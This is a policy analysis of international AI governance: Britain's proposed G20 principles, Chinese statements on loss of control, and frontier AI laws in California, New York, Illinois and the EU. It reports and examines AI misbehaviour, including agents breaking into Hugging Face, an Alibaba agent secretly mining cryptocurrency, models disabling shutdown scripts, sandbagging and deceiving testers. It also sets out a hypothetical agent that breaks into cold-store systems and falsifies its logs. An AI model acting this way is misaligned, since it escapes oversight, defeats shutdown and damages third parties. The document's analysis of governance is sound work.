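Shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer, *Andy Burnham's AI Question* (Manthorpe) concluded that AI was not a priority for him. But by September he was offering Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He also said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). His foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took the same message to the Security Council.

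Burnham gave his warning of 30 November in evidence to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, whose members question the prime minister. He based it on a letter he had received the day before from Britain's AI Security Institute. Byrne (2026) published the exchange, in which Burnham read out the letter's main passages, in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. It believed that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also called current safety methods seriously limited and found no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

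The institute twice described its judgement as "highly uncertain". Burnham quoted both passages to the committee and said he did not want to alarm anyone. His office was less careful in its press release, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), where he says that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. The institute considers this possible and worth preparing for, but someone who read only the press release would think the institute was much more certain than it is.

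### The four parts of the Manchester Compact

Burnham wants G20 members to agree on four principles, which his office calls "guardrails".

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency:** developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification:** outside experts check whether developers are managing the risks.
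- **AI for good:** the technology serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to meet the principle of control reliably. Read strictly, the principle might therefore rule out some of the models companies are now developing. Burnham did not say what should happen to a model that does not meet it.

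Verification is the most practical of the four, especially because Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the laboratories. Unlike the outsiders OpenAI let in for a few days after the July break-in, permanent inspectors would see how staff respond to an alarm as it happens and could compare what a company publishes with what it knows. The MP Liam Byrne told Burnham that this matters because Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. When Byrne asked whether the labs would accept the principles, Burnham replied that some people there thought intervention was needed. This is encouraging, but it is easier to agree that somebody should intervene than to give inspectors access to a lab's offices and computer systems.

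The fourth principle could cause trouble later. Burnham told the committee that developers should concentrate their models in the hands of good actors. That would reduce misuse but would concentrate power, and somebody would have to decide who the good actors are. The principle is also hard to reconcile with open models, which China promotes and whose benefits the Paris signatories, including Britain, want to preserve.

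The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Britain is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries and to the companies. The standards may matter more than the principles because a published test produces a result, while a government can endorse "control at every level" without changing anything.

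### A Cabinet committee now and a bill later

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Cabinet committees settle disputes between departments, and departments find it harder to ignore the outcome when the prime minister is in the chair. The committee's job is to promote the opportunities of AI and to manage it safely. These aims will sometimes conflict, for instance when a company offering to build a data centre in Britain dislikes a proposed rule, and it will then matter a good deal which aim Burnham puts first.

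His other domestic measures mostly concern cyberattacks. He told the committee that more AI-assisted attacks were reported in November than in the previous six months combined, and he suspected that AI tools had helped the people who attacked the Department for Work and Pensions. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill deals with the victims of attacks, and the government's summary of it includes no duty for an AI developer whose model escapes from a test. The Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

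In September, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. The government wants an international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham told MPs that his principles should start a conversation about global guardrails so that everyone was "talking the same language". There is a sensible case for this order, because the leading general-purpose models come from abroad, and a company facing a demanding rule in Britain alone might release its model there late or not at all. Parliament could also write a law around definitions that other countries later reject.

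The case for legislating now seems stronger for at least one measure, a legal right for the AI Security Institute to test models sold in Britain. Parliament could grant this right without waiting for the G20, so that the institute's access no longer depended on the goodwill of the companies and the US government. The law would give Britain something concrete to show other governments in 2027 and add substance to its promise in the Paris Call to help ensure compliance with national standards. If the G20 talks take a year and a bill takes another, developers could release several generations of models before any British rule applied to them.

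### How the wording changed between September and November

| | Finnish and Norwegian call | Paris Call | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | "Serious risks to safety and security" | Misuse and loss of control | AI that improves itself beyond human control |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators with sufficient access | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" | Experts who might work inside the labs |
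| Incidents | Governments share reports | Common classification and rapid alerts | Developers report quickly |
| New institution | Explore creating one | Explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help | None proposed so far |
| Status | Signed, not binding | Signed, not binding | Proposal for 2027 |

Over the ten weeks, the descriptions of the danger became more specific, but the plans for an institution became less ambitious. In September, the leaders imagined a body that could summon states. By November, the governments and companies in Paris were willing only to explore whether some mechanism would be useful. Part of the change may be because companies signed only the second text. Britain also needs American agreement at the G20, and President Trump rejects global governance of AI, so proposing a new institution would probably end the discussion early.

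### Leverage without the United States and China

Nine of the G20's 21 members have signed at least one of the two texts, counting the EU through the Commission's signature. The combined economy of the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia is at least as large as that of the United States, and companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing need customers there. If these governments made a common safety test a condition of sale, developers would have a strong reason to take it, and one test that many countries recognised would cost less than a different one in each.

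A condition of sale can also apply to work done abroad. European medicines regulators inspect factories in India before they let a drug into Europe, and India accepts this because its companies want to sell there. AI regulators could similarly ask for evidence of how a company monitored a model during training. This partly answers the objection that market rules take effect too late, although a developer could still run a dangerous experiment on a prototype it never intended to sell.

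Shared testing could help even if no government threatens to close its market. Iceland and Sierra Leone cannot each employ a team that knows how to test a frontier model for biological weapons skills, but they could use results from Britain's institute. Knowing what a model can do helps a government protect its hospitals and power stations. Governments can agree to work together on AI without permission from Washington or Beijing. On 12 November, for example, Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate more closely on computing power, AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

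Some of the signatories could also exert more pressure through chip supplies than through access to their market. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply important materials and equipment. Neither the September call nor the Paris Call mentions chips. Governments are unlikely to threaten to withhold the machines to obtain safety tests, because that would be a severe step against the United States, an ally that could retaliate in trade and defence.

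The same fear of retaliation weakens the argument from market access. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in the same week he asked for global rules. A government that relies on Washington for its defence will hesitate to shut out American products. Developers can also withhold products from a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept a new model out of the EU because it considered the rules unpredictable.

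Other governments depend on AI companies more than the companies depend on them. In an April 2026 speech, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said that five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier. When the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model in June, thinkers outside the United States panicked, according to Manthorpe. Governments will find it hard to threaten convincingly to ban a model if losing it for a few weeks causes panic.

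Supporters of the calls can cite the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Canada and Norway helped lead the campaign for it, and the use of mines fell sharply even though the United States, China and Russia stayed out. But the countries that signed the treaty had their own mines to destroy, while most signatories of the AI calls have no frontier model to control. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the September call, have since left the mine treaty because they fear Russia. A government that believed a rival was gaining a decisive advantage from AI might abandon a non-binding declaration much more easily than a treaty.

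Burnham could settle for less than the whole G20. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, describes his plan as a "coalition of the willing" and lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. Such a coalition could realistically agree on a common test, incident form and conditions of sale. It could not stop a training run in California or Hangzhou, and if people lost control of a model there, its members would face the consequences along with everyone else.

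## China's official and expert statements

DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading AI developers, are based in Hangzhou, and only the Chinese authorities could stop them from training a model there. The authorities' views on severe risk are hard to judge. On 16 November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that AI could threaten human survival. Two months earlier the foreign ministry had dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering".

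### The essay in Qiushi

*How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) is by Qing Yuan. Qiushi gives no biography or affiliation, and this may be a pen name, which party publications often use for commentaries. On 27 November the journal's website reissued the opening part under the title *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026).

The party's Central Committee publishes the journal Qiushi to explain its thinking to officials, who treat Xi Jinping's articles there as guidance. An essay by an unknown author carries much less weight. It shows that the editors found the argument acceptable, and officials can learn from it what they can safely say, but it does not commit any ministry to act.

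Qing Yuan's one-sentence warning follows passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and electricity systems, and weapons that shorten the time commanders have to decide. "More alarming," Qing Yuan writes, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, which could even create major risks that "threaten human survival". Elsewhere Qing Yuan writes that advanced agents already show signs of continual self-evolution and that conventional tests cannot predict the limits of their abilities.

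The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The blogger adds that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, more loosely as a burst of intelligence. On that reading, Qing Yuan might mean only a period of very fast progress. The rest of the sentence makes this less likely, because it mentions goals that diverge from human expectations and a threat to survival, both of which Western researchers fear from an intelligence explosion.

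Qing Yuan's proposed remedies are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan calls for better tools for finding security flaws and fakes, computing power and training for developing countries, and safety "red lines", which the essay does not define. Qing Yuan also says that each state should choose rules that suit its own conditions, and that governments should build a system of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Qing Yuan does not call for slowing AI development or limiting recursive self-improvement.

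Qing Yuan argues that countries should begin to cooperate where the politics are easiest, on climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because distrust between the great powers makes it hard to work together on military AI or joint risk assessments. This is a realistic way to build trust, but it leaves the threat to human survival until last, which is hard to justify if an intelligence explosion really is possible.

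### An earlier commentary on Hugging Face

Qing Yuan gives no example of a model escaping human constraints, but four months earlier a commentator writing as Zhong Yan discussed one at length on Qiushi's website, in *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets out of Control?* (2026). Zhong compared the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face to a student who leaves the exam hall and searches the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong saw no malice in the break-in, but warned that an agent can combine thousands of harmless steps into something its designers never imagined.

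Zhong cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely, and Yann LeCun's view that people project their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong leaned towards Hinton's view, writing that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk and no longer as science fiction. Zhong criticised American policy for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety, and the European Union for regulating too strictly. Zhong concluded that people must never refuse to develop or use AI because of the risk.

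Zhong's commentary, Qing Yuan's essay and the national safety framework of September all contain nearly the same long sentence about laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response that keep AI "always under human control". All three came after Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, so the wording probably comes from him. Human control is therefore the official line, but Qing Yuan went beyond it by connecting an intelligence explosion to AI's goals and human survival.

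### The national safety framework

The official text closest to the essay is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) by TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and published the framework on 14 September at the opening of the annual national cybersecurity week. It issued earlier versions in 2024 and 2025.

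TC260 writes in the preface that AI has begun to accelerate its own development through recursive self-improvement. It says that whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed what people can foresee and control "needs attention and vigilance". The committee wants timely action on risks to "human survival and development" and research into common principles for dealing with catastrophic risks. In the same section, it makes innovation and development the first priority.

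TC260 is more precise about how models misbehave. To finish a task, a model may take permissions and resources it was not given, bypass safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. The committee cites reports of models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of models that deliberately underperformed in tests. It also plainly refers to the Hugging Face case without naming it.

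The TC260 committee classes disobedience by AI models as a safety defect, alongside hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make up. It lists escape from human control separately, as a wider consequence of AI, with damage to society and ethics. TC260's engineers therefore seem to see disobedience mainly as a fault to correct, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sees it as a reason to stop developing advanced AI. TC260 also counts foreign export controls among the safety risks, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

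In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) analysed the previous version. In that version, TC260 warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote at the time that this brought existential risks into policy considerations. The 2026 version focuses more on agents and has an appendix on managing their risks.

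Companies do not have to follow the framework. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, described it as a yardstick regulators can measure companies against. It can also lead to firmer rules. Four months after the framework's first version, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and the government has since put some of those standards into effect. The ones Sheehan and Singer mention cover the labelling of AI-generated content. They add that control of politically sensitive material has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. Labelling requirements were therefore ready well before any comparable requirement to test whether a model resists being switched off.

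### A global plan and a promise of legislation

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, from July 2025, is less explicit about severe risk and does not discuss extinction. When Premier Li Qiang presented it in Shanghai, he also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan calls on governments to assess risks, test systems and share information about threats, but most of it concerns infrastructure, data, energy use and access for developing countries.

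According to Qing Yuan, China set up the organisation in Shanghai in 2026 in response to calls from the global south. TC260 wants to use it to coordinate development strategies, rules and technical standards. China created this international body for AI while Finland and Norway were still asking others to explore one. However, TC260 and Qing Yuan describe it as a place to cooperate, and neither mentions a power to summon states or inspect developers.

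On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported that month in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. These standards could cover training, the stage at which OpenAI's agent escaped in September. The promise of faster legislation calls for some caution, because the State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the plan for 2025.

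The commission also has a strong interest in rapid adoption. According to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), it helps run the "AI+" programme, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. If agents are as hard to predict as TC260 and Qing Yuan believe, this schedule leaves very little time to make them safe.

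### Whose control?

The September framework came out within days of two other official statements. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on 13 September about six kinds of AI risk, including threats to the security of the political regime. Lee, who works for an American organisation concerned with technological competition, notes that Chen put political security first. Chen feared that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, and more Chinese technology.

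The foreign ministry rejected Dario Amodei's proposal that developers coordinate their pace. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writes that Beijing sees such calls as an attempt to hold China back. Officials in Washington likewise worry that a slowdown would hold the United States back. A government can believe that AI is dangerous and still refuse to slow down, especially if it thinks its own companies are behind and a pause would keep them there.

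Lee argues that Americans mostly weigh safety against speed, while the Chinese weigh control against speed, by which she means the party's command of information, data and social order. The Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) blurs the issue further because it means both safety and security. When Xi said in Washington in September that AI must stay under human control, he could have meant control by humanity, by the state or by the party, which may not seem very different to a party that expects to govern indefinitely.

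According to the White House, Xi and Donald Trump agreed during that visit that their governments would hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. On 20 November, the day after the two met again in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, as jacquesthibs notes.

### Chinese scientists and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

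Several Chinese scientists have spoken about existential risk more explicitly than their government, and for longer. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, helped write *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a Science article that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Xue Lan, who also helped write it, has chaired the Chinese government's expert committee on AI governance, so the article's ideas have at least one direct route to officials.

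Yao and Zhang also founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in October 2023. Scientists have since met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, and they agree on a joint statement at each meeting. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines, including a ban on AI copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help. In Shanghai in July 2025, they focused on alignment and human control.

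The London meeting, at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, focused on misuse. The full statement appears in 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). It mainly recommends that states "recognise the common threat" from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse and commit to preventing both. The signatories expected that within a year, groups or individuals with very few resources would have some of a state's cyberattack capabilities. They assigned "a particular responsibility for coordination" to the leading AI countries, especially the United States and China.

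Their main requests were:

- Governments and developers should set thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities that trigger testing and, if necessary, a delayed release. They should write these "through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".
- Developers should give trusted defenders early access to powerful models and check the identity of users who want the most dangerous capabilities.
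- Developers of open models should filter the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data.
- Governments should require companies that make DNA to order to screen every request.

The statement mentions loss of control only near the end, where it says the trouble with cyberattacks should serve as a warning about broader risks, including loss of control. It concludes that "Preparing before capabilities emerge, rather than after, must now be the default posture."

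Misuse is probably the easier subject for a joint Chinese and Western text, because neither government wants terrorists to have a new virus and neither has to admit that its own companies might lose control of a model. But the signatories also raised an awkward point, writing that delays are particularly important for models whose weights anyone can download. Chinese companies are the leading suppliers of such models, and their government promotes them abroad. Yao and Zhang were therefore asking for a restriction that would significantly hurt Chinese developers, which makes their concern more convincing than a general warning would be.

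### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese companies say far less about severe risk. By December 2025, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the frameworks they had promised, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had not signed.

DeepSeek and Moonshot test their models. Lee cites a report that DeepSeek evaluates its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. DeepSeek's 2025 article in Nature about its R1 model included safety tests, mostly for harmful content and for tricks that get around the model's refusals. Moonshot's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 likewise included tests of how well the model resisted requests for harmful material. Such tests measure whether a model refuses to help, not how much it could help an attacker who has downloaded it and removed its safeguards.

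At the end of 2025, researchers linked to Alibaba published a technical paper about an agent called ROME. During training, the agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to do either. A firewall detected the activity. This was a small-scale loss of control, half a year before the break-in at Hugging Face. The researchers reported it openly, but only in a few paragraphs of a long engineering paper, and there was no public inquiry like the one that followed OpenAI's incident.

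None of Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent appears to have said publicly at what point it would stop development, and their ambitions make this omission more important. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in a September 2025 speech that the company's ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to the blogger jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu's speech is an obvious exception.

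Lee's explanation is that politically sensitive output is a more immediate danger to a Chinese company than a future catastrophe, because the company could lose its business over it. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed safety commitments organised by a domestic industry alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams and have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, but outsiders cannot easily check either promise. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has gone further and helped write a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. This is the closest Chinese equivalent to the frameworks of OpenAI or Anthropic, but it does not bind the companies that make the most capable Chinese models.

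### Real concern or diplomacy

The warnings are useful to Chinese diplomats. If AI endangers everyone, every country should have a say in governing it, and the American policy of export controls and exclusive partnerships looks irresponsible. Qing Yuan makes this case at length, and Zhong used an American company's accident to criticise American policy. The Qiushi essay appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, but the timing is weak evidence of a diplomatic motive because the journal comes out on the 1st and 16th of every month.

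There is better evidence that the concern is partly real. Qing Yuan wrote in Chinese for party officials, whereas Fu Cong's reported remarks to the Security Council in September did not mention AI escaping control. If the language were mainly for foreigners, the Security Council would have been the obvious place to use it. TC260's framework also came out at a domestic event. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the 2025 version was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, even though TC260 had also issued an English translation. They pointed out that China had used the UN meetings a week later to promote AI adoption instead.

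The two explanations are compatible. An official may worry about rogue AI and also see that the worry helps China's case abroad. The party also has its own reason to fear a system that nobody controls, because it wants to control everything important. Outsiders need to know whether the concern is strong enough to change what Chinese companies do.

A compulsory standard would be good evidence that China takes the risk to human survival seriously, if it required developers to test for loss of control and allowed a regulator to stop a model that failed. Chinese regulators already require companies to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public, so they could add tests for severe risks much faster than regulators in a country without such a system. If they continue to test chatbots mainly for political content, the statements about human survival will look more like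 diplomacy.

Beijing would give even stronger evidence that its concern is sincere if it delayed a leading open model because of how it could be misused, since China would lose some influence abroad. The incident channel with Washington is another test. Chinese officials have so far discussed American accidents in detail. A prompt report about an escaped Chinese model would embarrass them and give a rival useful information, so a government that wanted only the diplomatic benefits would have little reason to send it.

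## Laws that define catastrophic AI risk

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on severe risks from the most capable AI models, while China has promised AI legislation. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's duties for developers began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The state laws define the harm by numbers of casualties and dollars of damage, whereas the EU describes it broadly, without figures, and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice.

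### California's definition

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, in 2024. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. SB 53 turned those recommendations into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

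AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
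- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore covers both misuse and loss of control. It does not cover concentration of power, and legislators expressly excluded risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Because the harm must come from a "single incident," ten separate accidents that each cost $200 million would not meet the definition, despite causing $2 billion of damage in total.

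SB 53 applies to developers whose models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Most duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that they use internally and may never release.

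Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident can qualify even if the harm is far below the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, such as when a developer loses control of a model and one person is hurt. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

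Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers above the revenue threshold. A laboratory that trains a very large model with investors' money and sells very little must still report incidents, but the law sets no penalty if it fails to report them. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York first passed its RAISE Act with its own definition. Legislators then replaced it with California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it has occurred. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their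 main owners and contacts before they can operate a frontier model in the state.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version omitted outside audits and whistleblower protections. In return, New York gets a dedicated office within its financial regulator, funded by large developers, that can write further rules on reporting and publication. This power may prove more useful than the shorter deadline, because the office could demand more information after an accident without waiting for a new law.

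Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois's SB 315 the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, incident reporting begins in 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and can read unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

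This is much stronger than the White House Accord, which lets companies keep their audits private. But the auditor still mainly checks whether the company follows its own rules, as under the accord, and none of the three states sets a minimum level of safety that a framework must meet. Companies can be penalized for breaking ambitious promises, so their lawyers will probably advise them to promise less.

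The three definitions are almost identical, which saves companies work but also means any flaw in California's wording now exists in three states. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements its law matters for the rest of the country and the world. Congress could still override all three laws.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely because a model is so capable. The Act sets no threshold in deaths or money. Its rules currently apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). This is a tenth of the American figure, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce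 the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

The details are in the safety and security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", a definition that doesn't require anyone to be hurt.

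Before selling a model, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. The developer must reduce any unacceptable risk before going ahead. This is close to a duty to stop, although developers set the criteria for what is acceptable. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

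According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to models, require safeguards, and restrict or recall models. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, but those rules are separate from the duties on frontier models.

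The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It still prefers to begin with informal talks. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was blunter on 11 September, telling developers "to get their house in order" and warning that the Commission can recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

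| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same | "Systemic risk", with no figures |
| Loss of control | Part of the definition | Same | Same | One of four risks to assess under the code |
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | Same | Same | 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | Same | Same | None |
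| Published framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 | Framework goes to the AI Office; published summary if necessary |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Outside checks | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
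| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |

### An accident that costs $200 million

Suppose that in March 2028 a company with $2 billion in annual revenue sells an agent in all four places. Training the agent took 3 × 10^26 operations, so all four sets of rules apply. A shipping firm uses it to plan deliveries. The developer has instructed the agent never to enter other companies' systems, but it breaks into the controls of several cold stores in Illinois and the Netherlands and changes the settings to get its shipments into storage faster. Food and medicines worth $200 million spoil, but nobody is hurt.

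In the three American states, the developer may not have to report anything, because the damage is $800 million below the threshold. A prosecutor could argue that the same fault might easily have ruined a billion dollars' worth of goods, and that a catastrophic risk had therefore materialised. The company's lawyers would reply that the harm itself has to be that large, which is the more natural reading. The developer also lost control of its model, but it has to report that only if somebody dies or is injured.

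The answer could change if the agent had also altered its logs to hide the break-in from its developer. That deception might show a materially increased catastrophic risk, in which case the company would have to report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The company could therefore have to report the false logs but not the loss of $200 million of goods. This distinction makes some sense, because a model that hides its actions from its developer is a worse sign for the future than one that makes an expensive but visible mistake.

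Some other duties under American law would apply in any case. If the company had promised in its framework to monitor agents for break-ins and failed to do so, it could face a penalty in all three states. It could also face one if it misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, a safety employee who had good reason to think the next accident could be catastrophic could tell the attorney general, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. The yearly audit in Illinois might reveal weak monitoring, though possibly months later.

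In the EU, the developer would have to report the accident, because serious harm to property counts as a serious incident. The code allows 15 days to report property damage, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Because of the break-in, the five-day deadline would probably apply. The AI Office could then examine the model and require changes. If the company had broken the rules, the maximum fine would be about $60 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in each American state.

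None of the four regimes would compensate the owners of the food and medicines, who would have to sue under ordinary liability law.

The result would differ for a prototype that escaped during a test. The American state laws cover models that developers use internally, while the EU's duties apply mainly to models on its market. The code also covers risks during development, but the Commission would have a harder case if the company had never sold the model in Europe.

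### What happened after the real break-in

The invented accident resembles the break-in at Hugging Face, where agents also entered another company's systems and nobody was hurt. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The vetoed SB 1047 would have fit better, because it required a report within 72 hours when a model acted by itself in a way no user had requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

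Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that a month after a break-in by OpenAI's agents became public, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post", as 高雅 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

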